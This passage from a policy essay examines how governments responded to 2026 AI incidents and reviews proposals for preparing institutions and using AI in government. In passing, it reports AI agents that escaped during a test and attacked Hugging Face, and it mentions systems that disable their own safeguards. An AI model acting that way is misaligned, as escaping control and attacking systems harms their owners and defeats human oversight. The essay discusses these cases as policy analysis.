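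It did less well on lasting capacity, but it is too early to expect much. Of the seven institutions in the earlier table of American reforms, only one, the FDA's new powers, became law or opened within eight months of the crisis, and the table includes only cases in which reform eventually happened. If future reforms followed the same timetable, then even if a new law or institution was coming, there would be about a six-in-seven chance of not seeing it this soon. Someone who had thought it 50% likely that these events would produce a lasting institution should therefore lower that estimate only to about 46%.

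The accord's voluntary terms and the reversals over Mythos are disappointing, but they are weaker evidence for the pessimistic prediction than they may seem, because a government that adds little capacity has failed to learn but has not necessarily lost capacity to disruption. Political disagreement about regulation would be enough to explain much of Washington's record.

The June ban is the best evidence for the pessimistic view. A government acted out of fear of a weaker system, and this deprived defenders of tools and allies of information. This is close to the drastic but badly judged action that Leicht feared in his earlier essay. However, the loss lasted less than three weeks for many users, and officials may have learned from it to prepare better criteria.

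Late disclosure weakens both predictions. An unreported incident cannot prompt a reform, so governments may never learn some of the lessons the hopeful view relies on. The known incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only those that a company found and chose to reveal or that a victim noticed.

### A weak test

None of these events caused the mass disruption that the argument about weakened institutions is mostly about. No large group lost its income, no finance ministry lost its revenue, and hospitals stayed open. In the recovery model, each would be a shock that removed almost none of an institution's capacity. Governments survived a few such shocks, but that is little evidence of what would happen after several like the attack on Ireland's health service.

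The Australian case was also a weak test of the hope that incidents lead to stronger laws, because the breach that the public learned about had exposed nobody's personal details. A larger incident might have led to a stronger law, or to a more carelessly written one.

The listed cases are also not all independent. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because of the search that followed the Hugging Face attack, and nearly all the cases involve the same two developers. Both cooperated with investigators to some extent, but they might disclose less once Australia can prosecute a company for what its model has done.

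In some respects, 2026 was an easy test of how governments respond to incidents caused by AI. The agents displayed the fault that people worry about in dangerous AI, their developer admitted it, and officials were not also dealing with a depression or a wave of cyberattacks caused by AI. Job losses or fraud would give legislators a much less direct reason to regulate how companies train their models. Governments still acted slowly and relied mostly on voluntary measures, which is a somewhat worse sign than the same response would be in a harder year.

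An informative case would be one where an escaped agent was discovered while the specialists needed to respond were busy with another emergency. Services Australia took a day and a half to notice OpenAI's email in an ordinary week. An agency without working email, like Ireland's health service in 2021, would probably have taken longer.

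## Preparing institutions and using AI to run them

Software that read Services Australia's incoming mail might have flagged OpenAI's email within minutes instead of a day and a half. Governments could gain that kind of capacity before a disaster by using more AI in their own offices and preparing laws, staff and procedures.

### The adoption gap

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that the US government is falling behind private companies in using AI, and that a wide enough gap would leave it unable to respond to existential dangers. Private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, which left little for the civilian agencies that would handle most of the disruption from weaker AI. But civilian agencies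 disclosed more than twice as many AI uses in 2024 as in 2023.

Later figures suggest that individual officials have caught up faster than their agencies. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025) cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. An official who regularly asks a chatbot to shorten letters counts as a frequent user, so an agency could have many such people and still run its inspections as it did ten years ago. Companies have gone further, though not always carefully. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, cites a Deloitte survey of firms that already use AI. Almost a quarter made at least moderate use of AI agents, but only one in five had a mature way of governing them.

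Most of the causes Vaintrob lists predate AI. Agencies lack technical staff, buy slowly and run old computer systems, and an official who tries something new takes a risk for little reward. AI adds another difficulty because it needs well-organized data, and much government data is sensitive, scattered or still on paper.

Vaintrob expects the gap between companies' AI tools and the government's to grow, partly because a fixed delay matters more when progress is fast. Suppose the length of the longest task AI can do doubles every year, and the government's tools are always two years behind. When companies can give AI an eight-hour task, the government can give it a two-hour one. A year later, the figures are 16 hours and four. The difference has doubled, but the ratio is still four to one, so a fixed delay would not weaken the government further relative to the companies it oversees. A growing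 delay would, and Vaintrob thinks the delay may grow because companies that profit from AI gain experience and money that help them adopt the next version.

The uses Vaintrob proposes would help with most steps of a response. The government's standards agency could test new models faster, export-control officials could monitor compliance automatically, and legislators could search a huge number of submissions for possible compromises. Software would not make a divided legislature want to compromise, and she acknowledges that polarization and poor judgement matter too.

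Her remedies are mostly administrative. An agency could buy a product that another agency had already vetted. Technical staff would earn salaries closer to those in the private sector, and departments would replace old data systems. She wants safeguards to be few and easy to follow, since agencies will drop burdensome ones in a crisis, when safeguards are most needed.

She also recommends planning for government failure. If the federal government became largely ineffective, independent auditors or institutions in countries such as Britain and the Netherlands would have to do part of its work. If it neglected AI for years and then adopted it hastily after a crisis, teams of outside experts could join agencies at short notice, bringing tools they had already tested. Hasty adoption would be especially dangerous because AI systems would by then be more capable and officials would have little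 experience supervising them.

The evidence that government lags in adopting AI is stronger than the evidence that catching up would improve its response to an emergency. Nobody has compared how two agencies, one with AI tools and one without, responded to the same AI incident.

### When the AI stops working

Dependence on AI could reduce an institution's capacity when it is most needed. For example, an office might have 100 people who check 100 reports a day. After adopting AI, it keeps 30 people and checks 300 reports a day. If the AI is unavailable one day in 20, the office still averages about 287 reports a day, nearly three times as many as before. But on days without AI, the remaining staff check only 30, compared with 100 before the office adopted it.

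That would be well worth it for routine work. But in an emergency caused by AI, officials might have to switch off the model they were using to investigate, so the outage and the extra work could come on the same day. They could also lose a model for political reasons, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

The risk is greater when many institutions use the same AI model, because one flaw could expose every service built on that model. The Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares this to Microsoft Windows, which ran on so many computers in the 2000s that one worm could spread through all of them. Jackson expects "normal AI accidents", drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee every way in which failures will interact.

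An AI system could also fail more subtly, by continuing to work but giving bad advice. Vaintrob warns that whoever controls a government's AI might shape its behaviour in ways that are hard to detect. An agency that relied on a company's model to regulate that company would have a conflict of interest.

Vaintrob recommends backup systems and qualified staff who can take over. This costs money, because the office in the example would have to keep perhaps 60 people instead of 30. The staff would also need practice, as FEMA's response teams did, because people who have not checked a report by hand for three years may be slower than their predecessors.

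A government can also lose public trust by adopting AI too quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. But they think excessive caution also does harm, because people will turn to less accountable private services. These arguments support starting early with work where errors are easy to correct, and keeping people able to do the work that would matter in an emergency.

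### Building capacity before it is needed

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate it later. They argue that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will start too late.

Much of their plan would help governments notice dangers. Companies would send regulators confidential reports on their most advanced models. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required about five companies to send an email every few months, but it lapsed under Trump. The law would also protect employees who report a serious danger even if their employer has broken no law, since releasing a dangerous model may be legal.

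Other parts of the plan would speed up decisions. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. Changing the threshold would have required another act of the legislature, whereas a regulator with the authority to define which models the law covered could have updated it much sooner. To carry decisions out, Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private experts who could advise the government in an emergency. But the reservists' employers might need them at the same time, and some of those employers would be the companies under investigation.

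The main objection is that governments could misuse what they build. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan for this reason. They cite a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation with powers meant for use against foreign adversaries. The June directive against Anthropic also suggests that officials need better procedures more than new powers.

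*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), concentrates on using existing powers better. A president who declares a national emergency can activate more than 130 statutes and authorities. In 2024, CISA gave civilian agencies two days to disconnect a flawed network product. Congress can also act quickly. In March 2020, it passed its main pandemic relief act just over a week after negotiations began.

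Officials who had never studied these powers might pick the wrong one, so the CNAS report proposes that an interagency group plan for particular AI emergencies and report to Congress every quarter. Agencies and companies would rehearse their response together and review each real incident. The reviews could help people agree on what had happened, a step that most of the other proposals neglect.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and co-authors, looks beyond government. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. Society can avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. For a cyberattack on a hospital, that might mean deterring the criminals, blocking their software or restoring patients' records. These measures mainly help carry out a response, and remain useful even when the capability is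 too widespread to withdraw.

A new AI capability usually appears first in a few expensive models, and cheaper ones match it later. In a 2025 essay, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer and urges governments to use it to prepare. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos gave selected companies a buffer of this kind, but slower defences such as vaccines would need a much longer one.

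Buffers offer little protection against a misaligned system that is dangerous as soon as its developer has trained it. Such a system could do harm before its capabilities spread, leaving no time to adapt. Earlier preparations, such as well-defended networks, could still help if they happened to obstruct that system too.

Jackson argues that resilience can bring a country economic and military advantage, which gives governments a self-interested reason to prepare. For example, one country might gain 100 units a year from advanced AI but lose 50 to accidents and disruption. If a rival starts two years later, gains the same 100 and loses only 20, its total overtakes the leader's a little more than five years after the leader began. This argument may persuade politicians who care more about competition than about safety. But it covers only accidents that a country survives, and it assumes that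 the leader doesn't use its two-year lead to prevent the rival from catching up.

### What governments have paid for

Legislators have mostly chosen the least demanding measures. California and New York require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, WXXI News reported in October. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires more detailed documents, some of which go to a regulator. California also has new protections for whistleblowers who report catastrophic risks, but they cover only employees whose job is to manage those risks, so they might not help an engineer who found a problem by chance.

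Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026 that federal bills on AI evaluation had no serious chance of passing, and a bipartisan whistleblower bill was still waiting for a vote. The June executive order left testing voluntary. Winter and Bullock think that even Britain, whose testing institute is far better funded than CAISI, spends far too little.

Institutions can also lose capacity when the laws they rely on expire without being renewed. A law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats with the government lapsed on 30 September 2025. The main powers of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry, had also expired, and Congress had renewed neither by the time CNAS completed its report.

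### Slow or fast diffusion

How urgent these measures are depends partly on how quickly AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect its largest effects to take decades, as those of electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and reorganized the work, almost 40 years after the first central power station. They also point out that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Hospitals, courts and similar institutions adopt AI especially slowly because mistakes there can do so much harm.

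On this view, institutions have time to adapt, and the best policy is to build resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and keep functioning. In a slide presentation that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summarizes preparations for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track".

The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may reject an AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, but 76% of doctors in one survey had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without asking their institution. Its forecasters care most about adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone, so they can immediately use each model to help build the next.

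Both sides may be right about different groups. Criminals, AI companies and individual workers can start using a new model within days, while a ministry may take years to approve it. Disruption would then arrive as fast as the AI Futures Project expects, while institutions would adapt as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor describe. This would leave institutions less able to respond than if everyone adopted AI at the same speed, whether fast or slow.

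They also disagree about where the danger arises. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks come mainly from its deployment, so faster progress inside laboratories does not directly increase them. The attack on Hugging Face counts against this view, because the agents that carried it out were taking a test and no customer had deployed them for that purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not clearly outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That forecast looks less secure now that AI has beaten elite debaters in text conversations, although changing someone's opinion on a policy is easier than getting them to act against their interests.

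Both sides expect a world with weaker AI. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two groups wrote together, the forecasters say progress will be continuous but speed up sharply once AI automates AI research. They expect AI to transform the world within the next decade. The table compares how useful the main measures would be under each view.

| Measure | Step it mainly protects | If AI spreads over decades | If AI transforms the world within ten years |
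|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers and whistleblowers | Noticing | Evidence for later laws | Perhaps the only warning from inside a laboratory |
| Government model testers | Noticing and agreeing | Can grow gradually | Must be in place before the danger appears |
| Emergency plans and exercises | Deciding | Useful for ordinary AI accidents | Vital, but soon out of date |
| Reserve of outside experts | Carrying out | Ordinary hiring may be enough | Valuable, because there is no time to recruit |
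| AI in government offices | All except agreeing | Can wait for reliable tools | Needs an early start, with backups |
| Powerful open models for defenders | Carrying out | Strengthens defence | May spread dangerous abilities |
| Retraining for displaced workers | Agreeing, indirectly | Has time to pay off | May come too late |

Most of these measures have some value in both columns. Open models are the clearest exception, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that spreading AI widely might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend spreading it cautiously and being ready to change course. They describe transparency rules, technical expertise in government, early warning systems and whistleblower protection as helpful whatever happens with AI. Winter and Bullock support nearly the same list, although they think transformative AI may arrive within ten years.

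The AI Futures Project adds that a distant danger can still justify early work. Decades ago, doctors could have cheaply slowed the spread of antibiotic resistance by prescribing fewer antibiotics. Similarly, if dangerous AI were 25 years away, a modest investment now might avoid the need for a much larger one later.

Even so, governments have been reluctant to invest. Narayanan and Kapoor returned to this problem in May 2026 in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which defends resilience as an alternative to emergency restrictions. Resilience depends on ordinary policymaking working well, so it becomes harder to achieve if weaker AI damages policymaking first. Even people who expect AI to spread slowly therefore have a reason to start investing before the disruption is severe.

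### Where to put scarce effort

Leicht's argument implies that work on jobs, cyber defence and public trust can protect later decisions about superintelligence. The same work could also take people away from dealing with dangerous systems. Winter and Bullock say that governments should hardly worry about cost, but a government can borrow another billion dollars much faster than it can find another hundred people who know how to test an advanced model.

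Suppose avoiding catastrophe requires both a workable method of controlling a dangerous system and a government able to make companies use it. If the chance of having the method is 30% and the chance of having such a government is 60%, the chance of having both is 18%. Adding 10 percentage points to the chance of having the method raises the total to 24%, while adding 10 to the chance of having the government raises it only to 21%. If either increase would take the same effort, work on dangerous systems is the better use of it.

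If disruption reduces the chance of a capable government to 20%, the total falls to 6%, and the same improvements would raise it to 8% and 9% respectively. Strengthening institutions then becomes the slightly more useful of the two. Leicht's case is therefore strongest for people who expect weaker AI to seriously damage institutions and think a little effort could prevent much of the damage.

The calculation assumes that both improvements need the same resources, which is rarely true. Labour ministries already employ thousands of people to deal with unemployment, so ten AI safety researchers joining them would probably change little, but they might double the size of a small testing team. Specialists can still help with unemployment by giving finance ministries realistic forecasts of what AI will be able to do, which takes them much less time than designing a benefits system.

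Cyber defence overlaps far more with work on dangerous AI. Network monitoring that catches a ransomware gang may also catch an escaped agent. Logs that nobody can secretly alter would help investigators examine a fraud or settle a dispute over what a model did. Requiring companies to report near misses would cover both a chatbot that leaks medical records and a system that disables its own safeguards.

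Public trust is harder to divide in this way. A campaign to restore confidence in government may do little for AI policy, but an independent body that investigates AI incidents and publishes its findings could improve both. It would help people agree about small incidents and give them some experience of relying on its findings before a large incident occurs.

Ministers have more reasons to reassign a shared team because it has more uses. CNAS wants CAISI to lead the whole government's work on AI risks, and a small centre with that role could spend every week on the latest fraud or cyberattack. A government could require it to keep, say, ten of its 50 specialists on dangerous systems even during other emergencies. In an emergency, those ten would seem badly needed elsewhere, as Britain's pandemic planners did in 2019, so the rule would have to be one that no minister could suspend alone.

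Joint exercises could test whether such a rule works. Officials could rehearse a week in which ransomware closes hospitals, a laboratory reports an escaped agent, and the government's own AI tools are switched off. Ordinary exercises usually cover one emergency at a time, so they might not reveal that the plans for all three rely on the same few people.
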